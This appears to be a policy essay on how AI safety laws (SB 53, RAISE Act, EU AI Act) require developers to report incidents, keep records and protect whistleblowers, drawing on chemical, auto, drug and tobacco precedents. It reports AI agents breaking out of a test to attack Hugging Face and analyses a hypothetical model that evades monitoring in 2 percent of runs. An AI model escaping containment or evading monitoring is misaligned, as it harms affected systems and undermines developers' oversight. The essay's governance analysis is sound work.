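At best, legal protection puts whistleblowers back where they started, so some reformers want to pay them. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Under the same formula, a DuPont employee who had reported the cord blood sheet could have received between $1 million and $3.1 million from the 2005 penalty. A 3M whistleblower could have received at most about $456,000 from that company's settlement.

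The size of a fine limits any reward paid as a share of it. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent reward would be at most $300,000, which is little to a researcher whose shares are worth millions. A rule barring companies from taking back earned shares because of a disclosure would probably do more to encourage people to come forward. Rewards could also tempt people to skip the internal channel, or to wait while the violation and the likely fine grow.

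The case for wider coverage is stronger. Including contractors would have few drawbacks, and people who run tests or read logs are as likely to notice a problem as people with "risk" in their job titles.

Employers' concerns about trade secrets are real, because one file can contain both a safety result and a training method that is very valuable to competitors. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (about 2019), Katyal argues that trade secrecy also shields AI systems from scrutiny, and sees whistleblowing as a way to counter this. Federal law already gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

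Security is a better reason to limit who may receive a disclosure, and it may be why Anthropic left examples out of its public risk report. The first recipient should usually be an official with a secure channel, though officials can be careless. In June 2021 four EPA scientists complained about corruption in the division that reviews new chemicals. The Intercept (2021) reported that within minutes an official had forwarded the complaint to six colleagues, including at least one person named in it.

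Employees will sometimes raise mistaken alarms. Purdy calculated impossible probabilities, exceeding 100,000 percent in his worst case, which would have made it easy for a sceptical manager to dismiss him. Yet a year later Auer said that PFOS combined persistence, accumulation in the body and toxicity "to a high degree", while warning that the risk estimates remained uncertain. AI tests will probably produce more false alarms than chemistry, because the way a tester sets up a task can itself make a model behave oddly. That is a reason to send disclosures to people who can repeat the test, but not to punish employees whose reasonable concerns turn out to be wrong.

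In California, the disclosures go to the attorney general, whose office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. A low number could mean either that employees saw few dangers or that few of them dared to report one.

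## Disclosure duties for AI developers

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, but California said OpenAI did not have to report the attack because it fell short of the threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026. Illinois has also passed a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). How each law defines a reportable danger will largely determine what these governments learn.

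### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. The act defines release as making the model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish these summaries for a model that only it uses.

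Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. Cal OES collects these summaries, along with incident reports from developers and the public, through the confidential portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

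Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

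Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Only the clause on deception applies when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and no public account puts the damage anywhere near the $1 billion in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so only that clause was likely to cover the attack, and the state evidently thought it did not.

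Legislators had planned a broader law, but late changes narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm, removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these changes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the bill from 18 days before Newsom signed it.

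This makes the incident duty narrower than section 8(e) of the chemical law, which covers information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous. The duty in SB 53 mostly applies after a product has already caused harm. Under a trigger like California's, DuPont could have kept the cord blood result to itself because the baby was healthy.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She had complained that the earlier version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's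 four incident categories almost word for word.

New York's deadline is much tighter than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it decides that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by continuing to investigate once it has facts that would persuade a reasonable person. New York also has to agree to the schedule for internal-use summaries, while a California developer only has to tell the state what schedule it has chosen.

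A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will run the system, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The department can make binding rules, a power that the EPA lacked under section 8(e). If developers read the incident definition too narrowly, the department may be able to clarify it without waiting for a lawsuit, though a rule cannot remove the statute's requirement of harm.

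### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

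The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines. These range from 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. If the rules cover a model that is still being tested, the developer would plausibly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within five days.

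That is unclear. The act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and its preamble suggests that they generally do not cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes. The Code does refer to internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that signatories must describe how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But signatories give this description in a report about a model they intend to sell.

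The EU's rules are strongest on the regulator's power to get information from companies, which was the weakest part of section 8(e). The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company for an incomplete answer. When DuPont left the cord blood result out of its reply to a direct request from the EPA, the two sides argued about whether the agency had been entitled to ask, whereas the EU statute explicitly gives the AI Office that power. Companies that do not sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, are still subject to these powers and have to show by other means that they comply with the act.

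### Investors and Washington

Developers with listed shares also have duties to investors. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been listed for years, and Anthropic listed in November 2026. US securities law requires such companies to describe their main risks in regular filings and forbids statements that become misleading because of what they leave out. The law does not require them to disclose every important fact, and the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule. A company can therefore issue a general warning, like the one about insurance that Platkin LLP quotes from Anthropic's share-sale filing, without mentioning any test result.

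Securities law has more force when a company tells investors that something could happen when it already has. In 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept quiet about the flaw and told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer that writes in a filing that its agents "could" escape, when it knows that they have, would risk a similar lawsuit.

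Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53, and the White House has tried to weaken the state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as in tension with that policy. The order cannot repeal state statutes, so those laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

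California and New York can let developers meet their duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of each report, according to IRMI, an insurance-education publisher. California's act does not require a copy, so the state could be left unaware of incidents.

### The laws against section 8(e)'s failure points

The penalty column shows the maximum fine in days of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer in California and New York. The securities law figure instead uses Alphabet's settlement and its 2023 revenue.

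| Law | Who judges the trigger | When the clock starts | Who audits | Who may read the report | Penalty against revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, against a list made up mostly of injuries | On discovery; 15 days | Nobody has to | State officials, who may pass it to the governor, legislators and federal government; the public gets anonymised totals from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, or about 17 hours |
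| RAISE Act | The developer, but "reasonable belief" is enough | When it has the facts; 72 hours | Nobody has to, though the department can make rules | State officials, who may pass it on; the public gets anonymised totals from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, or about 17 hours, then two days |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, but the AI Office can demand documents | When it learns its model was involved; 2 to 15 days | The AI Office may test models; the Code generally calls for outside evaluators | EU and national officials | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or about 11 days |
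| Securities law | The company, by what would matter to an investor | The next regular filing; four business days after it judges a cyberattack material | Auditors check the accounts, not safety claims | Everybody | No fixed cap; Alphabet's settlement was about 10 hours |

Under all of these laws, the company still decides first whether something must be reported. The state laws narrow its discretion by listing specific events, but those lists leave out most of the early evidence.

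SB 53's fines look weak beside those under Section 8(e). Those penalties grew with each day a company failed to report, so the EPA arrived at $183.8 million for one unreported sheet of blood results. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Unless a court treats every day as a new violation, a developer that hides an incident for ten years faces the same maximum as one that reports it a month late. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones.

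The incident-reporting deadlines all start when the company discovers or learns of an incident, so none of them shortens the delay before staff read the logs.

### One test result under every law

Suppose that on 10 March 2027 a large, publicly traded developer finishes testing a model used only by its own staff in California, New York and Europe. The model evades the company's monitoring in 2 percent of runs, but nobody is harmed.

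California exempts the company from filing an incident report if it designed the test to see whether the model would evade monitoring. If it was testing something else, such as coding ability, and the evasion was a surprise, it has to consider whether the model used deception and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it answers yes to both, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services by 25 March. Otherwise, no report is due.

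The result may also belong in the confidential summary of risk from internal use. Summaries are due at the end of each quarter, so the state could learn of the result on 31 March, or on 30 June if the developer finishes its assessment too late for the March deadline. But the act requires a summary of the assessment, not of each result in it, so a sentence saying that the company had tested its monitoring and considered the remaining risk low might be enough.

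New York's answer is the same, with two differences. If the evasion counts as an incident, the report is due by 13 March, or 72 hours after the facts support a reasonable belief. The summary goes to the Department of Financial Services on the schedule it has approved. (Had the tests taken place in March 2026, the developer would have owed New York nothing.)

In the EU, the developer probably has nothing to report, because a serious incident requires serious harm and the model is not on the market. The AI Office could ask about the result while checking a product the same company sells, but it would have to suspect something first. If the developer later decides to sell the model in the EU, it must describe the risk to the AI Office before doing so.

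Investors would probably hear nothing either. The developer is not allowed to claim in a filing that its monitoring catches everything, but a 2 percent rate in a test is unlikely to be material to the share price. No general federal law requires the developer to report the result to anyone else.

The company could therefore obey every law without disclosing the 2 percent rate. But if staff start 10,000 runs a day and the rate is the same in ordinary work, the model would evade monitoring 200 times a day. The rate might well be lower outside a test that invites the behaviour, and an official who saw the figure could ask whether the company had checked this.

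### Proposals for reporting internal use

Delaney and colleagues want developers to report when the risk changes. A model would be in scope if it posed more risk than anything the company had released, for example by being more capable or having fewer safeguards. The developer would have to argue that using the model is acceptably safe, based on whether it has the ability, inclination and opportunity to cause harm. If new evidence undermined that argument, the developer would have to update the regulator within 14 days. A quarterly report would catch small changes that had added up.

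The 2 percent result would probably require an update by 24 March, since it is relevant to both inclination and opportunity. The paper also recommends a low threshold for including misbehaviour that staff observe during internal use.

Quarterly summaries alone can miss the entire period between a model's first internal use and its announcement. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. A developer could start using a model just after one summary and announce it well before the next.

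The paper's advice on what a report should contain would also have ruled out some of the ways DuPont avoided disclosure. A report should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it leaves out any recommended kind of evidence, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap. But the developer would still decide whether its safety argument had failed, and following the advice is voluntary.

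The authors would keep one part, information about insider threats, wholly confidential. This includes who has access, how the company vets staff and how it watches for theft. It would go to regulators in a separate annex, because it could show a dishonest employee what to avoid. The authors compare this to penetration tests, in which hired hackers probe a company's defences and the company rarely publishes the findings. They also suggest that developers consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read what they publish.

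*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking developers how long their models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It also proposes asking how the models score on tests of misalignment and whether the company has tried to make them fool its monitors. The 2 percent figure would directly answer the last question.

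The paper proposes that companies publish high-level answers and give sensitive details, such as how they divide their computing power and exactly where models work in their training process, to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Competitors could copy the methods, and news that a rival had moved much of its computing power to automated research might push others to speed up. For less sensitive facts, such as which models belong to the same family, a short delay before publication might be enough. The paper acknowledges that confidentiality cannot remove a company's fear of what the regulator itself will think.

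This sort of access has some precedent. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had agreed to this, but another developer could refuse.

California may make outside checks compulsory. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for state-written standards, wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and use. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither is described as making audits mandatory, which is why the recommendations matter. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised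 to act quickly in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026), and Newsom wants Congress to treat the state's rules as a minimum.

### Fixed triggers in other industries

Some industries must report events whether or not they consider them significant. Congress imposed such a duty on carmakers in 2000, after Ford and Firestone were slow to act on tyres linked to fatal crashes. Every quarter, large manufacturers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts of death and injury claims, complaints, warranty claims and other reports, sorted by model and component, without first deciding whether a part is defective.

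A regulator can enforce a duty to report specific events, such as death and injury claims, without arguing about what counts as a substantial risk. Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports over 11 years and blamed data-entry and coding errors. It paid $70 million in 2015.

Disclosed data is useful only if someone understands it. General Motors did not recall cars with a faulty ignition switch until 2014, about a decade after its engineers first saw the problem. NHTSA had early-warning data on those cars, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised how the agency analysed it.

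A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction in a patient taking an approved drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days, even if it doubts that the drug caused the reaction. "Serious" is defined by a fixed list of outcomes that includes death, a hospital stay and a birth defect, and "unexpected" means that the drug's label does not mention the reaction. Under a similar rule, DuPont would have had to report the two babies with birth defects in 1981, whatever it believed about C8.

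The closest existing disclosure duty for AI concerns driverless cars. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. It later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. The fixed trigger got the regulator a report, but the report omitted the most important fact, as 3M's report on PFOS in animals had.

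A counterpart for AI developers could require quarterly reports of the total number of runs and counts of those in which an agent reached a system outside its permitted environment, evaded or disabled a monitor, or used credentials that nobody had given it. The 2 percent result would appear in these counts even if the company thought it harmless. Carmakers receive customer complaints whether or not they are looking for defects, but an AI developer would count only what its own monitoring detects, so companies with the best monitoring might look the worst.

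### The objections

The EPA suspended its guidance on contamination in 1991 partly because it feared receiving too many reports, and the FDA's experience suggests that this fear is reasonable. Between 2006 and 2014, the FDA's cancer-drug office received an average of about 17,700 urgent safety reports a year from trials. When its medical officers read a random sample of 160, they judged only 22 informative. Reviewers who have to read hundreds of useless reports are more likely to miss an important one.

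This is a good argument against requiring an urgent individual report for every event, but it is much weaker against quarterly counts, which software can screen. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the main choices California faces. It also says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. At present, too little information looks like a bigger danger than too much, since the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify.

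Security is a stronger reason for restricting what developers publish. A full account of how a model evades monitoring could help a thief or another model do the same. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and limits access to internal-use reports to staff who need them. Even so, a government office would hold a collection of weaknesses from several companies, which would attract hackers. But secrecy is needed mainly for the method, so a company could publish, for example, that a model evaded monitoring in 2 percent of test runs in March without saying how.

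The hardest objection to answer is that reporting duties may discourage testing. If only bad results create a duty, a company can reduce its duties by testing less, much as the division at 3M avoided "negative data" by refusing to fund a study. SB 53's exemption for tests designed to elicit deception presumably exists partly for this reason. It spares the companies that test hardest from extra reporting, but it also leaves out the results that outsiders are least likely to get any other way.

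It would be better to require the tests as well as the results, so that a company gains nothing by not looking. American law does part of this for medicines. Companies must enter most trials after the earliest phase in a public register when they begin, and usually post the results within a year of finishing, whether or not the drug worked. But researchers reported in 2020 that only about 41 percent of the trials they checked had posted results on time, and that the government had not yet fined anybody. They could work out that figure because the register showed which results were missing.

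## Keeping, deleting and shielding records

Some of the DuPont papers that Robert Bilott sorted through were half a century old. DuPont's staff had written down what they found and the company had kept it, although no lawsuit over C8 was in sight for most of that time. Another company could leave much less to find if its staff wrote less, deleted more, or passed their findings through lawyers and claimed attorney-client privilege.

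### Instructions not to write

In his resignation letter, Richard Purdy complained that 3M had told people working on fluorochemicals "not to write down our thoughts or have email discussions" because of how their speculations might look in discovery. He wrote this in March 1999, eleven years before Minnesota sued, so he was not writing to help anyone's lawsuit. Swanson told Congress that 3M had also instructed employees to mark PFAS documents as privileged whether or not a lawyer was involved. 3M disputed this account from the state.

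Purdy wrote that the instruction had "stymied intellectual development on the issue". Judging the risk of a new pollutant involves a chain of rough estimates, such as how much PFOS is in fish, how many fish a seal eats and what dose harms it. Scientists improve these estimates by sharing and debating them. Purdy's own assessment, which put the probability of harm above 100 percent, reads like a draft that no colleague had reviewed. He wrote that the instruction also stifled discussion of the ethics of 3M's decisions.

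The rule did not always hold. Kris Hansen's typed notes recorded a colleague's memory of the lawyers' advice in 1979. Around 1988, a 3M employee wrote that it was not in the company's interest to "perpetrate the myth" that its surfactants were biodegradable, and predicted that 3M would be embarrassed when the truth came out. Swanson described a professor whom the state believed 3M had paid at least $2 million. The professor reviewed about half of other scientists' studies on these chemicals before they were published, and he told 3M that his timesheets left "no paper trail" to it.

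Lawyers have good reasons to tell employees to be careful about what they write. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) gives the example of an employee who writes "this is negligence" in a note. An opponent could present that loose phrase as the company's conclusion, so lawyers advise staff to label opinions as opinions and to stay within what they know. That makes the record more accurate. But the brief also quotes a legal manual that advises companies to have employees stop writing memos about a dispute altogether. If the dispute is over whether a product is safe, the product's safety team could hardly do its job under that instruction.

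AI developers start with an advantage in keeping records, because an agent's software normally logs each step the agent takes, even if nobody wants a record. People still have to interpret the logs, and they do that in chats and meetings.

### When a company has to stop deleting

American companies may delete most of their own records on a schedule. The duty to preserve relevant records begins when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone sues. A letter threatening to sue is enough, and an accident that injures someone usually is too, but a vague sense that a product might one day lead to lawsuits usually isn't. Once the duty begins, the company has to issue a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to stop deleting anything relevant. OpenAI had good reason to expect litigation once it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A developer that sees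 a strange result in a private test has much less reason to expect it, and may delete the record.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since 2015, limits what a judge can do about lost electronic records. It applies only if the company should have kept the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information isn't available elsewhere. If those conditions are met and the loss has hurt the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm, for example by letting lawyers tell the jury about the gap. The judge may tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or end the case in the opponent's favour, only after finding that the company intended to keep the information from its opponent.

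So even gross carelessness isn't enough for the heavier sanctions. This protects companies that lose data by accident, but intent is hard to prove when the best evidence of what the records contained is gone.

Destroying records can also be a crime under *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, which sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress added this section in 2002, after the auditors of the energy company Enron had shredded documents. The law can apply before an investigation starts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, includes an investigation that is only "contemplated", so the crime would cover a manager who deleted a test result today because a federal agency might ask for it next year.

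The section protects only federal investigations. A developer that deleted logs to obstruct California's attorney general would fall under state law, which makes destroying evidence a misdemeanour only if the person knows that the record is about to be produced. Neither law covers a company that deletes its logs every 30 days as a routine practice.

### McCabe and the 1998 clear-out

Rolah McCabe began smoking at 12 and was dying of lung cancer at 51 when she sued British American Tobacco's Australian company (BAT) in late 2001. BAT had already destroyed thousands of documents, according to *Appendix 16.1 McCabe v British American Tobacco and its aftermath* (Liberman and Flintoff, 2019). The company had suspended its document destruction while other smokers' lawsuits were running, then lifted the hold when the last of those cases ended in March 1998.

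The destroyed documents included most of what BAT had gathered for an earlier case. BAT had put images of some 30,000 documents on disc, summarised most of them and rated each from 1 to 5 by how much it could hurt or help the company in court. It also destroyed the summaries and ratings, so it could no longer identify what was missing. Nobody disputed that BAT expected more lawsuits at the time.

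The trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, concluded that BAT had destroyed the papers to deny people like McCabe a fair trial. He struck out its defence, and a jury awarded her $687,560. The Court of Appeal overturned the judgment later in 2002, after McCabe had died. It accepted an innocent explanation of BAT's policy and held that destroying documents before a lawsuit begins is wrongful only if it amounts to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. McCabe's lawyers had alleged neither, as Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* explains.

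Later evidence supports Eames. Frederick Gulson, the company's in-house lawyer in 1989–90, testified in an American case that the "Document Retention Policy" was a plan to get rid of damaging papers under the guise of housekeeping. He said the written policy was deliberately neutral because opponents might obtain it. The American judge, Gladys Kessler, found him credible. McCabe's family settled with BAT in 2011 on confidential terms.

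Since September 2006 it has been a crime in Victoria to destroy a document that is reasonably likely to be needed as evidence, according to Mondaq's *Document Destruction* (2006). In civil trials where documents are unavailable, a second act lets the judge presume disputed facts, reverse the burden of proof or strike out a defence, whichever makes the trial fair. The American rule depends on what the company intended, while Victoria's civil rule depends on how the loss affects the other side. The Victorian rule is better for hidden safety findings, because the injured person is no better off if the company deleted the evidence innocently.

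### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. When Epic Games sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google did not stop the deletion for employees under its litigation hold, but left each of them to decide which chats were relevant and save them.

Judge James Donato ruled in 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the case. As a remedy, he told jurors they could infer that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google. Edelman, a critic of the company, quotes the instruction in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. The jury found for Epic, though nobody can say how much the instruction contributed.

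Two other federal judges then considered much the same conduct and imposed no sanctions. In August 2024, Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went to avoid a paper trail, according to the ABA Journal's *Antitrust Law*. In April 2025, Leonie Brinkema said that Google's loss of evidence and misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", as Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports. Both judges had already found Google liable on the remaining evidence, so they saw no need for a sanction. That is reasonable in a single case, but it means that a company that deletes evidence may win as a result, and faces no extra penalty if it loses anyway.

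Google has said it takes its duty to preserve documents seriously, and in 2023 it changed the chat settings for employees under a legal hold. If an AI developer's safety staff discussed a worrying test result in a chat set to delete automatically, the discussion would probably be gone before anyone considered suing.

### When privilege gives way

Gulson said the tobacco company's policy also had staff send documents through a lawyer, with a note that they were "for the purpose of legal advice", so that unprivileged papers would look privileged. The federal government accused Google of something similar, and Swanson says 3M did the same. A false label gives no legal protection, but someone has to persuade a judge to check whether the document is really privileged.

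Real legal advice can also lose its protection. Privilege exists so that clients speak frankly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law, and courts withdraw it when a client uses the advice to commit a crime or fraud. This crime-fraud exception mattered in the American tobacco cases because the industry's lawyers had chosen and supervised scientific research, and the companies then claimed privilege over it. In 1992 a federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, ruled that the exception applied to some of the research documents. An appeals court set his order aside, and it removed him from the case because his strong language made him appear biased.

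In Minnesota's suit against the cigarette makers, a state judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ordered the companies in 1998 to hand over about 39,000 documents they had claimed as privileged. The official who reviewed the documents had read samples and ruled on whole categories, and the companies objected that each document deserved its own decision. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the industry settled weeks later. Sampling probably exposed some genuine legal advice, but nobody could have read every document in time for the trial.

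The recent case closest to an AI developer's safety research involves Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which the District of Columbia is suing over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four documents, then took them back, claiming they were privileged. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ordered Meta to return them in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

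The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits. In two, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation on harmful content that researchers had planned to give to executives.

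Williams rejected two of the District's arguments that Meta had waived privilege. The first relied on a 2021 public statement by Meta's head of global affairs, who denied that the company hid unwelcome research. She held that a public statement waives privilege only if it reveals the legal advice itself. The second relied on researchers' general answers in depositions, which she held didn't waive privilege either. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers to obscure its liability, which was enough for the exception to privilege to apply. She did not decide whether Meta had actually done so.

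Meta replied that these were routine discussions between a client and its lawyers and that nobody had deleted any findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). Two California courts examined the same four documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the crime-fraud exception. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The state judge held that advice about the direction of future research, or about whether to publish it, stays privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

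The disagreement continued through the summer. In June the federal court again refused the exception but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that in July the District's appeals court left Williams's orders standing. Meta had asked for emergency relief that requires a clear and indisputable error, so the court did not fully endorse her reasoning. By September Meta had agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion, and lawyers for injured users wanted an independent official to check its privilege claims, according to Law360's *In re*.

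The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that Williams's standard could expose any advice on reducing legal risk, since all such advice makes a company's liability harder to prove. This is a strong objection, and the California test is clearer. The California test works well for an edited report, because plaintiffs can compare the drafts, but not for a study that lawyers stopped before it started, which leaves no drafts. Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, where a lawyer's advice not to run an evaluation would normally stay secret.

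A company can also lose privilege by arguing that it acted in good faith. Authors suing OpenAI over its training data wanted to know why it had deleted two collections of books in 2022. OpenAI first said it was no longer using them, then claimed its reasons were privileged. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over lawyers' messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal.

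### What the AI laws require developers to keep

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lets developers redact their published safety documents but requires them to keep the redacted material for five years. It sets no retention period for other records. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep, for as long as a model was in use plus five years, enough detail about their tests for an outsider to repeat them. The governor's rewrite replaced that version with text that Delaney and colleagues describe as substantially identical to California's.

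The European Union's Code of Practice goes further, but it applies only to companies that sign it. The table compares these rules with two older American ones.

| Rule | What companies must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever they redact from published safety documents | 5 years |
| RAISE Act | Presumably the same, since the text follows California's | 5 years |
| EU Code, model documentation | Descriptions of evaluations, their results and the safety measures | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
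| EU Code, serious incidents | Data gathered for incident reports | At least 5 years |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Allegations that a chemical harmed employees' health | 30 years |
| FDA rules for laboratory safety studies | Raw data, including data from abandoned studies | Usually 2 to 5 years |

The imaginary developer's internal model evaded monitoring in 2 percent of test runs on 10 March 2027. The developer never released the model, so it published no report and redacted nothing. Unless it expected a lawsuit or an investigation, it could delete the test transcripts the next day. If the state later received a misleading summary of the risk, nobody could show that it was misleading without the transcripts.

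The European rule has a similar gap, because its ten-year period starts when a model goes on the market. A description of an evaluation also leaves out what a reader would most want to check, such as what the model wrote and how the company scored it. The EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that rule doesn't cover an AI developer's internal use of its own agents.

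Records of abandoned evaluations are the easiest to lose. A team may drop a test because it was badly designed or because the first results were alarming, and an outsider can't tell which without the results. The FDA wrote its rule in the 1970s, after inspectors found laboratories with missing and falsified animal data. It requires a laboratory to keep raw data, including worksheets and notes, for at least two years after it completes, terminates or discontinues a study. An equivalent rule for AI would cover transcripts, scores, the code that ran the test and the reason for stopping.

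Storing test logs would cost very little. If a developer ran 10,000 agent tests a day and each left a megabyte of text, a year's logs would come to about 3.65 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $900 a year. Storing the logs from a thousand times as many tests would still cost less than $1 million a year. Securing the logs would cost more, because they may include instructions for making weapons or a list of weaknesses in the company's own systems.

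Staff chat is harder to regulate. A law that made developers keep every message for years would record a lot of gossip and might lead staff to have the important conversations in person, as 3M's instruction presumably did. A narrower rule could require the company to record each decision to release, restrict or keep using a model, along with any objections from the safety staff. If a similar rule had covered 3M's decisions about its chemicals, Purdy's assessment would have been on file whether or not the section 8(e) committee agreed with it.

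### The fight over ChatGPT logs

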